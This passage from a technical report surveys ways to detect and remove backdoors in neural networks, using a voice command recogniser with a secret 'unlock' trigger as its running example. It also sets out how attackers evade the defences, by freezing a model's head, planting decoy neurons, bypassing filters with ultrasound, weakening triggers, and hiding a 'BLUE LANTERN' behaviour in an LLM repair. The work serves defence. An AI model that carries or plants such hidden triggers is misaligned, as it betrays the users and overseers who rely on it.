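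Classifiers that read individual weights have to handle neurons that appear in different orders. Swapping two neurons inside a layer, along with all their connections, moves weights to different places in the file but doesn't change the model's outputs. Two models trained from different random starting points may do the same job with their neurons in different orders. The order doesn't affect averages or singular values. The research institute SRI built a neural network that reads weights and produces the same output regardless of neuron order. On models that detect malicious PDF files, it scored an ROC-AUC of 0.67 from histograms of the weights and 0.80 from the raw weights. But reading raw weights takes so much memory that ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights would not fit on a 24-gigabyte graphics card.

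A third method, a linear classifier, treats a model as one long list of weights, keeps up to 1,000 of the most informative, multiplies each by a learned coefficient and adds up the results. The table gives the ROC-AUC of all three methods.

| Round | Weight statistics | Order-independent network | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text summary round, January 2022 | – | 0.77 | – |
| Locating objects in images, August 2022 | – | 0.88 | 0.96 |
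| Image classification, September 2022 | – | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| Detecting malicious PDF files, December 2022 | 0.99 | 0.80 | – |
| Locating objects in images, February 2023 | 0.75 | – | 0.52 |
| Agents crossing a grid, July 2023 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Answering questions about text, August 2023 | 0.95 | – | 0.97 |
| Agents crossing a varied grid, August 2023 | 0.95 | – | 0.89 |
| Detecting Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | – | – |
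| Detecting malicious network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | – | – |

Most of these scores are high, but a method that works in one round can fail in another. The linear classifier did no better than guessing on the object-locating models of February 2023, on which trigger inversion scored 0.93.

The probabilities these detectors give can also be misleading. TrojAI scored them with the same −ln p loss that classifiers use in training. A detector that always answers "50% likely" has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. In the network-traffic round, the weight-statistics detector had a loss of 0.97, so its probabilities were worse than that constant answer, even though it ranked the models better than chance.

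### Small models, large models and models trained from scratch

Reese and colleagues report that detection from weight statistics became less accurate as model size increased, with the dataset and type of trigger held fixed. A backdoor in a large model can consist of many slight weight changes that add up, while one in a small model needs bigger changes to individual weights. The number of features may also contribute to the drop, since larger models yield more of them, and a detector with more features needs more example models to learn from.

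The command recogniser in the example is small, but the contractor probably trained it from scratch. The linear classifier did well mainly on models that started from the same public weights, which keeps their neurons in roughly the same order. On models trained from random starting points, it scored only 0.54 for handwritten digits and 0.44 for German road signs. Sorting the weights in each layer by size, so that their original order no longer matters, raised these scores to 0.87 and 0.90. But sorting discards information about position, and it lowered the score from 1.00 to 0.80 on one group of models that shared a starting point.

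The device maker chose the architecture, so it could train its own clean and backdoored recognisers as examples. In a test on small pictures of clothing, 20 example models were enough for the sorted classifier to score above 0.95. It scored up to 0.99 even when the test models had a different trigger from the examples. Training 20 small recognisers would take little computing. But the contractor's training settings and recordings would differ from the device maker's, and those differences also affect the weights. Nobody has reported testing this method on speech models.

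### Probing the last layers with random numbers

A 2026 method needs fewer example models for each architecture. In *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) use the same idea as the San Diego team, that a backdoor enlarges the set of internal values that lead to the attacker's answer. They skip most of the model and feed random numbers directly into its head, the last part, which turns features into scores. For each answer i, they compute the average probability over N random inputs,

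rᵢ = (1/N) · Σₙ pₙᵢ,

and flag the model if the largest rᵢ is above a threshold. In a recogniser with 12 outputs, perfectly even responses would give each answer an average of 8.3%. If "unlock" averaged 60%, the engineer would have good reason to look further. Honest heads are uneven too, so the threshold has to come from examples. The researchers used 85 clean and 485 backdoored models for this, or roughly 40 to 50 for each architecture.

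The main test covered 4,850 backdoored and 426 clean image classifiers. The method detected 99.03% of the backdoored models and correctly identified the attacker's chosen answer. It also flagged nine of the clean ones (2.11%). Each check took about 13 milliseconds. Poisoned training data with correct labels may not produce one dominant answer, so for this case the researchers used a variant that compares the whole pattern of responses with that of clean models. The variant detected 86 of 88 backdoored models but also flagged three of 30 clean ones.

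A contractor who knows about the method can evade it easily. Yu and colleagues trained clean models, froze their heads and then poisoned only the earlier layers. Detection fell to 10.7% on one dataset and 5.0% on another, while the models lost less than one percentage point of clean accuracy. Feeding the random numbers into the model one block earlier raised detection to 92.1% and 89.3%, but an attacker who expected this could presumably freeze that block too.

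### Subtracting a reference copy

If W is the reference copy and W′ the delivered model, an engineer can measure how far the weights feeding each neuron have moved. For neuron i, the length of the change is

dᵢ = √( Σⱼ (w′ᵢⱼ − wᵢⱼ)² ).

Ordinary fine-tuning changes most neurons a little, because nearly every weight contributes to the error on each example and the training program adjusts each of these weights in small steps that partly cancel out. Someone who plants a backdoor by editing a few neurons by hand has to change those neurons' weights a lot, because they must produce the whole backdoor. The made-up numbers below show the difference in a layer with six neurons.

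| What happened to the model | d₁ | d₂ | d₃ | d₄ | d₅ | d₆ | Largest ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest fine-tuning | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 1.2 |
| One neuron edited | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Honest fine-tuning, then the same edit | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 9.0 |
| Fine-tuning on poisoned data | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 1.2 |

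An edited neuron stands out in the weights even after honest fine-tuning, but a backdoor from poisoned data doesn't, because the same training program put it there in the same small steps as everything else in the model.

Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, tried this comparison on language models. The test flags any row of weights (usually the weights feeding one neuron) whose change is more than three standard deviations above the average. In all seven edited models, the largest change was between 28 and 226 standard deviations above the average. The highest figure came from Phi-2, which has 2.78 billion weights. The edit changed about 0.0002% of them and, on eight test prompts, left the model's most likely next word unchanged at every position. An acceptance test would probably have missed this edit, although it was obvious after subtraction. Three of the seven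 models didn't produce the full payload when tested, so their results show only that the method finds edits, not that it finds working backdoors.

False alarms are a bigger problem. Tanveer compared three versions of the same 3-billion-weight Llama model: one with a direct edit, one with a backdoor from poisoned fine-tuning, and one with harmless fine-tuning.

| Version | Weight arrays changed | Largest change, in standard deviations | Flagged |
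|---|---|---|---|
| Direct edit | 3 | 20.43 | Yes |
| Backdoor from poisoned fine-tuning | 196 | 14.64 | Yes |
| Harmless fine-tuning | 196 | 14.08 | Yes |

As with Neural Cleanse's threshold, some rows will exceed a limit of three by chance, about 675 out of 500,000 if the changes follow a bell curve. Chance would almost never produce a figure of 14, so harmless fine-tuning evidently changes some rows much more than others. Raising the limit to 17 would clear the harmless model and still catch the direct edit, but it would miss the poisoned model. Tanveer's results cover only one model of each kind, which is too few to determine where the limit should be. The number of arrays changed is a clearer sign of a direct edit here, although an attacker could hide this sign by fine-tuning the whole model afterwards.

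Searching for memorised text gave the opposite result. Tanveer used a test based on the scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues, and found the payload phrase in 31 of 39 texts generated by the poisoned model, but neither the payload nor the trigger in texts from the edited model. Both tests are therefore worth running on a language model. A command recogniser generates no text, so searching for memorised text can't reveal its backdoor.

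TrojAI's results suggest that subtracting a reference model can sometimes help reveal a backdoor planted by poisoned fine-tuning. Most of the models in those rounds were fine-tuned from public weights. Subtracting a reference model first raised the linear classifier's ROC-AUC from 0.90 to 0.96 on the object-locating models of August 2022 and from 0.90 to 0.97 on the question-answering models. Unlike a fixed limit on the largest change, the classifier could learn which differences mattered, because it had more than a hundred labelled models from each round.

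### Finding edited neurons without the original

Zeng and colleagues, who edited dormant neurons to backdoor AI agents, also tested how well those edits could be detected without a reference copy. The test used 114 edited models, all variants of three originals, and 103 clean public models.

Their detector examines the last feed-forward layer, where the edits are. For example, it checks whether the weights leading into and out of any neuron are unusually large, and whether a neuron's output points strongly towards one word. The researchers based some checks on their knowledge of how the edit works and others on an AI system's analysis of the weights. After training on 151 of the models, the detector caught 32 of the 35 edited models held out for testing (91.4%) and wrongly flagged three of the 31 clean ones (9.7%). The combined checks did better than any single one. The test favoured the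 detector because the training and test sets shared the same three original models and the same editing method. The detector might completely miss an edit to a different layer.

The team also asked two AI agents to inspect every model. The agents could examine the weights and run the model for up to two hours, but they had no reference copy and no hint about the trigger or where to look. They could answer "tampered", "clean" or "undetermined". The last column also includes a few audits that failed.

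| Auditor | Models | Judged tampered | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

If either agent reports a backdoor, that is strong evidence that the model has one, since the two agents together reported backdoors in clean models only three times. A clean verdict is much weaker evidence, because Opus 5.5 cleared 47 models that had a backdoor. Astra never declared a model clean. Each agent inspected each model only once, so the results don't show whether a second audit would reach the same verdict.

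In an earlier trial, an older Claude model found all seven edited neurons in a backdoored model and recovered part of the payload, but its instructions had included the location of one of them as an example. Another session with the same instructions mistook a normal feature of language models for tampering and so wrongly flagged the clean original as backdoored.

Tanveer's own scanner can also run without a reference copy. It inserts rare tokens into prompts and checks the replies for suspicious requests, such as one to open the computer's calculator. It labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious". It also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious", so it cleared none of the models. Tanveer had adjusted the scanner's rules using some of these models.

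Pogorelec reports that Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers behind the edited-neuron attack, said reliable detection requires comparing a model's weights with the originals. Microsoft advises doing this before deployment and after every update. Zeng and colleagues didn't test the comparison, but Tanveer's results support the advice for direct edits.

### What to ask the contractor

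A contractor that adapts a public speech model can tell the device maker which model and version it started from. The device maker should then download a reference copy of that version from the original publisher, because a copy from the contractor could already contain the backdoor.

The comparison is most useful when the contractor says it left the public model unchanged and trained only a small model on its outputs. Every weight in the public part should then match exactly, and any difference needs an explanation. This would expose a contractor's tampering with the public part, or a sabotaged copy, such as the siren-triggered HuBERT, that an honest contractor had downloaded by mistake. It wouldn't detect a backdoor in the small model, which can carry one by itself, as the connector did in Fortier and colleagues' tests.

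If the contractor fine-tuned the whole model, subtraction can still reveal a crude edit, but a backdoor taught through poisoned recordings, like the voice-triggered ones in Whisper, may look like the rest of the training. Subtraction also cannot reveal a backdoor that the publisher put in the public model, because both copies contain it.

The contractor should deliver the full-precision weights with the neurons in their original order. Rounding shifts nearly every weight slightly and can hide small changes, while reordering neurons creates large differences throughout the weights without changing the model's answers. Fine-tuning doesn't reorder neurons, so a model delivered with its neurons reordered is suspicious for that reason alone.

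If a recogniser was trained from scratch, as in the example, the device maker has no original model's weights to subtract. It has to rely on detectors trained on other models, on the search for triggers, or on both. Once it has approved a version, it can compare later updates with that version, provided the contractor made them by fine-tuning it rather than training a new model. This comparison could reveal an edit by someone who joined the contractor after the launch, but not a backdoor already in the approved version.

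### Linear probes on internal activations

A model's activations, the values its neurons produce while it processes an input, can also reveal a backdoor while it is active. Reese and colleagues tested linear probes, simple classifiers that read the activations at one layer, on 40 backdoored language models from TrojAI. They ran each model on texts with and without its trigger, then subtracted the average activations for texts that didn't set off the backdoor from the average for texts that did. The difference is a direction, and the further a new text's activations lie along it, the more likely the backdoor is active.

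To check whether the probe was just recognising the trigger's last word, the researchers also tested it with that word alone added to the clean texts. The best probe for each backdoor had a median ROC-AUC of 0.993 with or without the added word. This figure is slightly inflated because they chose the best layer using the test results. In most cases the signal was nearly at full strength by the fourth layer.

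The average ROC-AUC was 0.998 when the payload always came immediately after the trigger in training, but 0.865 when it could appear anywhere after the trigger. The lower score may be because the model had not yet begun to produce the payload when the probe read its activations.

The researchers could build these probes because they knew every trigger. The device maker doesn't know the trigger, so a probe can't help it find an unknown backdoor. If a search found a suspicious sound, an engineer could add it to some of the 10,000 test recordings and use a probe to see where in the recogniser the response to it begins.

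## Filtering triggered inputs and repairing the model

A device maker that can't prove a model has no backdoor may still have to ship it. The maker can check incoming sounds for a trigger while the device is running, or change the model's weights in the hope of destroying any backdoor. Most of these methods don't require knowing the trigger, but a maker that doesn't know it will find it hard to tell whether they have worked.

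### Mixing a command with other speech

A secret sound that turns any command into "unlock" often still works when another voice plays over the recording. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses this to detect triggers. The device makes several copies of an incoming recording, mixes each with a different clean recording from its memory, and runs the model on every mix. The answers should normally vary, because each mix contains two words. If the model gives the same answer with high confidence for every mix, the incoming recording probably contains a trigger.

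Entropy measures the wavering. If there are N mixes and the model gives answer i a probability of pₙᵢ on mix n, the score is

H = −(1/N) · Σₙ Σᵢ pₙᵢ · log₂ pₙᵢ.

A model that is always completely certain scores 0, and one that is always split evenly between two answers scores 1. In the made-up example below, somebody says "stop" and the device mixes the recording with four others.

| Word mixed in | Answers without the secret sound | Entropy | Answers with the secret sound | Entropy |
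|---|---|---|---|---|
| "left" | "stop" 50%, "left" 50% | 1.00 | "unlock" 99%, "stop" 1% | 0.08 |
| "go" | "go" 50%, "stop" 25%, "no" 25% | 1.50 | "unlock" 99%, "go" 1% | 0.08 |
| "yes" | "stop" 80%, "yes" 20% | 0.72 | "unlock" 99%, "yes" 1% | 0.08 |
| "down" | "down" 60%, "stop" 40% | 0.97 | "unlock" 99%, "down" 1% | 0.08 |
| Average | | 1.05 | | 0.08 |

The device maker can set the threshold without a triggered recording. It computes the score for each of its 10,000 clean recordings and picks the value that 3% of the scores fall below. The speaker would then reject about 3% of genuine commands, or roughly four a week in a household that gives 20 a day.

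On image classifiers, STRIP usually caught every triggered picture while rejecting 1% of clean ones. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019), a follow-up by the same group, applied it to two networks that recognise ten spoken digits from Warden's dataset. The trigger was a burst of noise. The researchers used 100 mixes per recording. At a false-alarm rate of 3%, STRIP missed 3.55% of recordings with a working trigger on one network and 5.45% on the other. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.5% raised these figures to 8.05% and 9.25%.

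STRIP relies on the trigger working with almost any command. If a backdoor turns only "stop" into "unlock", mixing in other words can disrupt it. Gao and colleagues planted such a backdoor in an image classifier. It worked on 98.2% of pictures from seven classes but on fewer than 20% from the two classes the attacker didn't want to affect. They concluded that STRIP appears ineffective against it unless the defender has triggered examples to learn from. They also warned that an attacker could train a model so that clean and triggered inputs have similar entropy.

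### A test designed for audio

Some audio triggers, such as a room echo or an emotional tone of voice, may stop working when another voice covers them, and STRIP then lets the recording through. *STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, March 2026) adds a second test for this fragility.

STEP distorts the incoming recording in 11 ways that leave the words intact, for example by adding noise or echo, filtering the sound or changing its speed. A good recogniser should give the same answer each time. If the distortion breaks a trigger, the answer changes from "unlock" back to "stop". STEP also mixes the recording with other speech 15 times, using five recordings at each of three mixing strengths. It records only whether the answer changes, so it works even if the model returns a label without probabilities. Two simple detectors, trained only on clean recordings, then score how unusual the pattern of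 changes is, and STEP combines their scores.

The main experiment used LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, and a model that identifies 251 speakers. Wang's team planted seven different backdoors by poisoning 20% of the training data, and each worked more than 95% of the time. The table gives each method's equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of triggered recordings it misses equals the share of clean recordings it wrongly flags.

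| Trigger | STRIP | STEP |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tone | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Ultrasonic tone | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Natural sound | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Raised pitch with a short high note | 14.5% | 8.5% |
| Musical effect applied to the whole recording | 19.0% | 8.1% |
| Emotional tone of voice | 29.7% | 6.8% |
| Room echo | 30.2% | 7.5% |
| Average | 13.5% | 4.5% |

STEP needs both the mixes and the distortions. Its equal error rate was 45.3% on the emotion trigger with the mixes alone, close to guessing, and 17.5% on the fixed tone with the distortions alone. Three other methods first developed for images mostly failed. One of them, SCALE-UP, checks whether the model's output stays the same when the input is amplified, but the speech models in this experiment first adjusted every recording to a standard volume, which cancelled the amplification.

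Wang and colleagues also tested command recognisers with 12 outputs, as in the running example. The equal error rate was 4.4% with the original architecture but 10.6% and 11.7% with two others. At these rates, a household that gives 20 commands a day would have about one false alarm a day with the original architecture and about two with either of the others. Customers might tolerate these false alarms if the speaker only asked for a PIN, but not if it ignored the command.

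The researchers also played triggered recordings through a loudspeaker in a meeting room and recorded them on three phones. STEP flagged every recording in which the attack worked. But all 180 recordings contained a trigger, so the test did not measure the false-alarm rate for commands spoken in a real room. An attacker who knows about STEP would want a trigger that survives distortion but stops working when other speech covers it. Wang and colleagues argue that these aims conflict, and leave attacks designed to evade STEP to future work.

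### Filters in front of the recogniser

A filter can remove some triggers without detecting them first. A low-pass filter removes everything above a chosen frequency. Resampling can do much the same, since converting a 16 kHz recording to 8 kHz and back discards everything above 4 kHz. Either method can remove an ultrasonic tone if the device samples fast enough to record one. Wang and colleagues cite TrojanModel, an attack on full speech recognition whose carefully optimised trigger also failed after this kind of processing.

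Triggers at the same frequencies as speech are much harder to filter out. The faint pattern that Zhang and colleagues designed lies below 8 kHz, so a filter strict enough to remove it could also remove part of the words. *Hidden in Plain Sound* (Bartolini, Stoyanov and Giaretta, 2024) describes another way to evade the filter, developed by Zheng and colleagues in 2023. The attacker plays ultrasound, which the microphone converts into a lower-frequency sound that the model has learned to respond to. A low-pass filter in the software can't stop this attack because it runs after the conversion.

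Voice-activity detection is more selective. A small model estimates how likely each short slice of sound is to contain speech, and the device passes on only the slices with high scores. To test this, Bartolini and colleagues first planted backdoors in the smallest version of Whisper, which has 39 million weights. They fine-tuned it on instructions for a laboratory robot, recorded by seven people. They placed a sound, such as a finger snap or a car horn, before or after the speech in up to 5% of the training recordings, and added a command such as "Shut down" to the transcripts of those recordings. With 5% of the recordings altered, the model's output included the added command about 90% of the time when the sound came before or after speech.

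They then put Silero VAD in front of Whisper and had it score slices of 32 or 64 milliseconds. Turning down the volume first helped because it lowered the scores of other sounds while those of speech stayed about the same. The filter almost eliminated attacks that used a finger snap or a hydraulic lift. The car horn was harder to remove, and attacks using it still worked about 60% of the time when it followed speech. The researchers suggest that the preceding speech raises Silero's score for the horn, since each score depends partly on earlier slices.

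The filter also removed some real speech. Whisper's word error rate on clean recordings rose from 1% to 4% with the settings the researchers recommend, and to as much as 9.5% with aggressive settings.

These tests used audio files in which the trigger never overlapped the command. In the running example, the secret sound plays while somebody is speaking, so a filter that keeps every slice containing speech would keep the trigger too. In Ye and colleagues' attack on speaker recognition, short stretches of silence set off the backdoor, and Silero VAD did not stop it. Bartolini and colleagues suspect that Ye's team ran Silero VAD only with its default settings.

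The next table shows which triggers each method is likely to stop. The "little use" ratings are mostly inferences from how the filters work, although Lin and colleagues did find that Silero VAD left most of their emotion triggers working.

| Trigger | Low-pass filter | Voice-activity detection | STRIP | STEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasonic tone | Removes it | Untested | Catches it | Catches it |
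| Audible sound before or after the words | Little use | Often removes it | Probably catches it | Probably catches it |
| Audible sound during the words | Little use | Little use | Usually catches it | Usually catches it |
| Faint pattern at speech frequencies | Little use | Little use | Untested | Untested |
| Room echo | Little use | Little use | Often misses it | Usually catches it |
| Changed pitch or emotion | Little use | Little use | Often misses it | Usually catches it |
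| One person's natural voice | Little use | Little use | Untested | Untested |

### Delay and memory on a small chip

A low-pass filter needs very little computation or memory. One that combines 64 neighbouring measurements needs about a million multiplications a second at 16 kHz, delays the sound by two milliseconds and takes up a few hundred bytes. Voice-activity detection needs a second neural network. It slowed Bartolini and colleagues' system, but the system still processed a recording in less time than it took to play. But their system ran Whisper, which is much too large for the kind of chip that runs a command recogniser.

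STRIP and STEP need more computation because they run the recogniser many times. On a graphics processor, STRIP with ten mixes added 6.1 milliseconds to a calculation that normally took 4.6. A graphics processor can handle the mixes together, but a small chip might have to run them one by one. If each run took 20 milliseconds on such a chip, ten mixes would add 0.2 seconds, STEP's 26 runs would add about half a second, and the 100 mixes used in the spoken-digit tests would add two seconds. Neither team measured the delay on a small chip.

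The device also has to store clean recordings for the mixes. One second of 16-bit sound at 16 kHz takes 32 kilobytes, so ten take 320 kilobytes. One of the spoken-digit networks would take only slightly more, 370 kilobytes for its 370,000 weights at eight bits each. The device can keep the recordings in cheap permanent storage, and the chip can load them one at a time.

The device maker could avoid most of this effort by running the check only when the recogniser outputs "unlock". Customers asking for music would then notice no delay or false alarms. The maker would have to set the threshold using its roughly 833 genuine recordings of "unlock".

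### Retraining on clean recordings

The simplest repair is to fine-tune the model on clean, correctly labelled recordings. The device maker needs the full-precision weights for this, since it usually can't retrain a compiled file. It also has to keep some recordings out of the training so that it can test the repaired model fairly.

Fine-tuning on clean data barely changes neurons that respond only to the trigger, so *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) first removes neurons that stay idle on clean inputs. The method records the average activity of each neuron in the last convolutional layer on clean inputs, then deletes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active. When accuracy drops below a set limit, it stops deleting neurons and fine-tunes the remaining network, which recovers most or all of the lost accuracy.

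Pruning alone worked fairly well against ordinary backdoors. On a spoken-digit recogniser, it reduced the attack success rate from 77% to 13% while lowering accuracy by no more than four points. But an attacker can prepare for it by pruning a clean model, training the backdoor into the remaining neurons, and then putting the deleted neurons back as decoys. The defender then deletes the decoys and leaves the backdoor in place. Against this attack, pruning reached 13% only after lowering the digit recogniser's accuracy by 55 points.

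The preparation makes the backdoor easier to remove by fine-tuning, because the neurons that carry it are now active on clean inputs too. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Model | No repair | Fine-tuning only | Fine-Pruning | Fine-Pruning, prepared attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, with sunglasses as the trigger | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits, with noise as the trigger | 77% | 43.5% | 2% | 0% |
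| Street signs, with a sticker as the trigger | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% | 36.6% |

Fine-Pruning never lowered accuracy on clean inputs by more than 0.2 points in these tests, and the fine-tuning took a few minutes on powerful graphics processors. The street-sign figures are higher partly because any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker.

The spoken-digit result is encouraging for the recogniser in the example, but its trigger was a fixed noise. Cai and colleagues report that their backdoors based on pitch and timbre largely resisted clean fine-tuning. Pruning substantially reduced the attacks' success rates only when it removed many neurons. They attribute this to their triggers, which alter the whole recording in a complex way, so no small set of otherwise idle neurons carries the backdoor.

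### Unlearning, distillation and deliberate forgetting

If a trigger search has produced a suspicious sound, the device maker can train the model to ignore it. It adds the sound to some of its own 10,000 clean recordings, keeps the correct labels, and fine-tunes the model on these together with the unaltered recordings, so it needs no new data. Training on "stop" with the sound added, still labelled "stop", can change the weights that fine-tuning on clean recordings alone may leave unchanged. But the reconstructed sound often differs from the planted one, so the model may learn to ignore the reconstructed sound and still respond to the planted one. If the contractor planted two triggers and the search found one, the other could remain.

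Distillation trains one model, the student, to copy another, the teacher. In the most thorough version, the student starts with random weights and is trained only on the teacher's outputs for clean recordings. None of these recordings contains the trigger, so the student is never trained to copy the teacher's response to it. The recordings don't need labels, because the teacher's outputs replace them, but training a student from scratch takes many recordings. A less demanding version uses a teacher to guide the fine-tuning of an existing model, by making the student's internal responses resemble the teacher's. Reese and colleagues cite work in which this neutralised backdoors with 5% of the clean training data, which would be 5,000 recordings in the example.

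*Selective Amnesia* (2022) describes a more drastic repair. The defender first trains the model on clean inputs with random labels to erase both its normal behaviour and the backdoor. Training it again on correctly labelled inputs restores the normal behaviour but not the backdoor, because none of these inputs contains the trigger.

On digits, German road signs and small photographs, the method suppressed the backdoor and kept most of the model's accuracy. It used clean data equal to 0.1% of the training set for the forgetting step and 10% for the recovery step. The device maker would need 100 recordings for the first step and 10,000, all it has, for the second. On models from the TrojAI competition, recovery data equal to 0.1% of the training set was enough to suppress the backdoors completely.

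### TrojAI's repair rounds

TrojAI added repair to its competitions in its second phase. The organisers gave each team's program a model that might or might not contain a backdoor, sometimes with a few examples, and then measured the repaired model on hidden clean and triggered inputs. They scored it with a measure called Fidelity. If A₀ and A₁ are the attack success rates before and after the repair, and C₀ and C₁ the clean accuracies, then

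Fidelity = (A₀ − A₁) / A₀ × C₁ / C₀.

If a repair cuts the recogniser's attack success rate from 98% to 10% and its clean accuracy from 95% to 93%, the repair's Fidelity is 0.898 × 0.979, or about 0.88. With that score, the secret sound would still open the door one time in ten. A repair that reduced the model to guessing among 12 answers would score only about 0.09, even if the trigger no longer had any effect.

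For models without a backdoor, the organisers set the first factor to 1, so a program scores well on them by doing no damage.

The best result that Reese and colleagues report for images came from the research institute SRI. Its program corrects the model's internal activity on each input by comparing it with the activity on 300 clean pictures, without changing the weights. The attack success rate fell to 7%, and clean accuracy on the backdoored models was 96%. Fidelity was 0.97 according to the results table, or 0.94 according to the text, compared with 0.52 for simple pruning. But SRI had trained its program on 288 similar street-sign models, half of them with known backdoors, and a device maker has no such collection.

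Language models were much harder to repair. On the leaderboard that Reese and colleagues reproduce, the best entry had a Fidelity of only 0.52, and the triggers still worked 66% of the time on average. The leaderboard averages imply that about 43% of the models had no backdoor, so a program that changed nothing would have scored about 0.43. Another entry reduced the triggers' success rate to 40.5%, but its repaired models scored only 25% on a four-option multiple-choice knowledge test, no better than guessing.

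Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is "still unsolved". Repairs can reduce the threat, but the defender can't be certain that nothing remains. The device maker in the example can't even calculate Fidelity because, unlike the organisers, it doesn't know every trigger.

### Why some backdoors outlast retraining

Clean fine-tuning almost erased the voice-triggered backdoors in Whisper-medium. But Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that backdoors in language models can persist through safety training, the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and otherwise behave well. *A Useful Weight Repair Can Carry a Second Behaviour* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) cites that result as a reason for concern about hidden behaviour in edited models.

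Whether clean fine-tuning removes a backdoor seems to depend more on whether it changes the weights the backdoor uses than on whether the model handles audio or text. Voice-triggered backdoors in Qwen2.5-Omni survived some clean fine-tuning, and the sticker backdoor in the street-sign model barely weakened. A voice trigger in a transcription model probably depends on features the model also needs for ordinary speech, so training on ordinary speech disturbs them. A detector made of otherwise idle neurons can remain almost unchanged after the same training.

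Safety training has a similar gap. It corrects bad answers that appear during training, but a model with a backdoor can give good answers to every prompt that lacks the trigger. Training then has little to correct, so the backdoor can remain. Large models also have more spare capacity to retain it.

The amount of retraining matters too. The backdoor in Hu and colleagues' command-line agent survived further clean training, but one of Souly and colleagues' backdoors slowly weakened. The siren backdoor in HuBERT lost most of its effect after a much longer repair than usual. A device maker therefore shouldn't assume that a short round of fine-tuning has removed a backdoor just because it worked on another model.

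### A repair that adds a hidden behaviour

A device maker that finds a backdoor may ask the contractor, or another company, to repair the model. In November 2026 Mendoza-Smith showed that a change that improves a model can also add a behaviour nobody asked for. Mendoza-Smith started from the mathematics repair by Takehi and colleagues, in which GPT-6 Astra had changed 130,188 of a small language model's weights, or 0.016%.

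Mendoza-Smith changed only the values of those same weights. The altered repair made the model begin its output with "BLUE LANTERN" when a particular tag appeared at the end of the prompt. The phrase appeared on 94.7% of 283 prompts with the tag and on none of the same prompts without it. Similar tags triggered the phrase once in that test, but in 6% of cases on another set of prompts.

The altered repair kept almost all of the improvement in mathematics. On a standard set of 500 problems, the original model was right 7.7% of the time, the honestly repaired one 51.5% and the altered one 50.5%. Mendoza-Smith rebuilt the altered repair three times, for about $9 each, with similar results. An ordinary training program computed the new values, so the experiment doesn't show that an AI asked for a repair would add a hidden behaviour by itself.

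The altered repair would look normal to a buyer who checked only that the model had improved and that the supplier had changed few weights. Subtracting the original model would show changes at the same 130,188 positions as in the honest repair, but with different values. The device maker should therefore treat a repaired recogniser as a new delivery and repeat the search for triggers, even if the sound that exposed the first backdoor no longer has any effect.

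## How far detection can go

Most detectors look for a trigger that works on nearly every input. TrojAI tested them mainly on models with such triggers, because its organisers usually included a backdoored model in a round only if it responded reliably to its trigger. An attacker could still plant a backdoor with a less reliable trigger.

### Backdoors that work only sometimes

Reese and colleagues tested how much this mattered by running detectors on models that were too unreliable for the official tests. In the language-model round of April 2024, every trigger had to work more than 95% of the time, and detectors from four teams had a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0 on those models. On 12 models whose triggers all fell short of 95%, the same detectors' scores varied widely, and the worst fell to about 0.5, which is chance. With only 12 models, moving one from the top of a detector's ranking to the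 bottom lowers its score by 0.08, so one or two misjudged models can't explain a fall that large.

A question-answering round from August 2023 gave a milder result. The organisers measured triggers with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the model's output gets closer to the attacker's answer. Official models had to score above 0.75, while most of the weaker ones scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The median detector's ROC-AUC was less than 0.05 lower on the weaker models. One possible reason is that weight analysis, which doesn't need a working trigger, did well in this round.

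Riaz and Yu deliberately weakened ordinary backdoors in image classifiers by fine-tuning the classifiers on triggered pictures with the correct labels, stopping once the trigger worked only occasionally. Accuracy on clean pictures hardly changed. All four defences they tried, including Neural Cleanse and STRIP, caught the original backdoors but missed the weakened ones. The table shows the results for DeBackdoor, which searches for a trigger and scores the best one it finds from 0 to 1.

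| Images | Clean model | Reliable backdoor | Weakened backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Small photographs | 0.11 | 0.91 | 0.16 |
| German road signs | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.15 |

The weakened models still scored slightly higher than the clean ones, so a lower threshold might catch some of them, but it would also cause more false alarms.

A device maker that finds a trigger can repair the model by training it to ignore that trigger. Riaz and Yu's method is almost the same as this repair. If the device maker stops the repair too early, the model could pass a scan and still occasionally open the door.

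An unreliable backdoor can still be useful to an attacker. Riaz and Yu's attacker keeps a copy of the model, tries variations of a triggered picture on it, and submits one that works. This is harder with sound, because the room changes the recording before it reaches the microphone, but a burglar can try again. If the secret sound works 20% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. At the same rate, an online video that plays the sound near 20,000 speakers would unlock about 4,000 doors.

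### Clean models with exploitable shortcuts

A "natural Trojan" is a weakness that behaves like a backdoor although nobody planted it. It usually comes from a shortcut in the training data. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies aerial photographs. Schools often have football pitches and military bases rarely do, so the model may label a base with a pitch as a school. An army that knew this could disguise a base by building a pitch. Similarly, if most of the contractor's recordings of "unlock" came from a room with a humming fridge, the recogniser might learn to associate the hum with "unlock".

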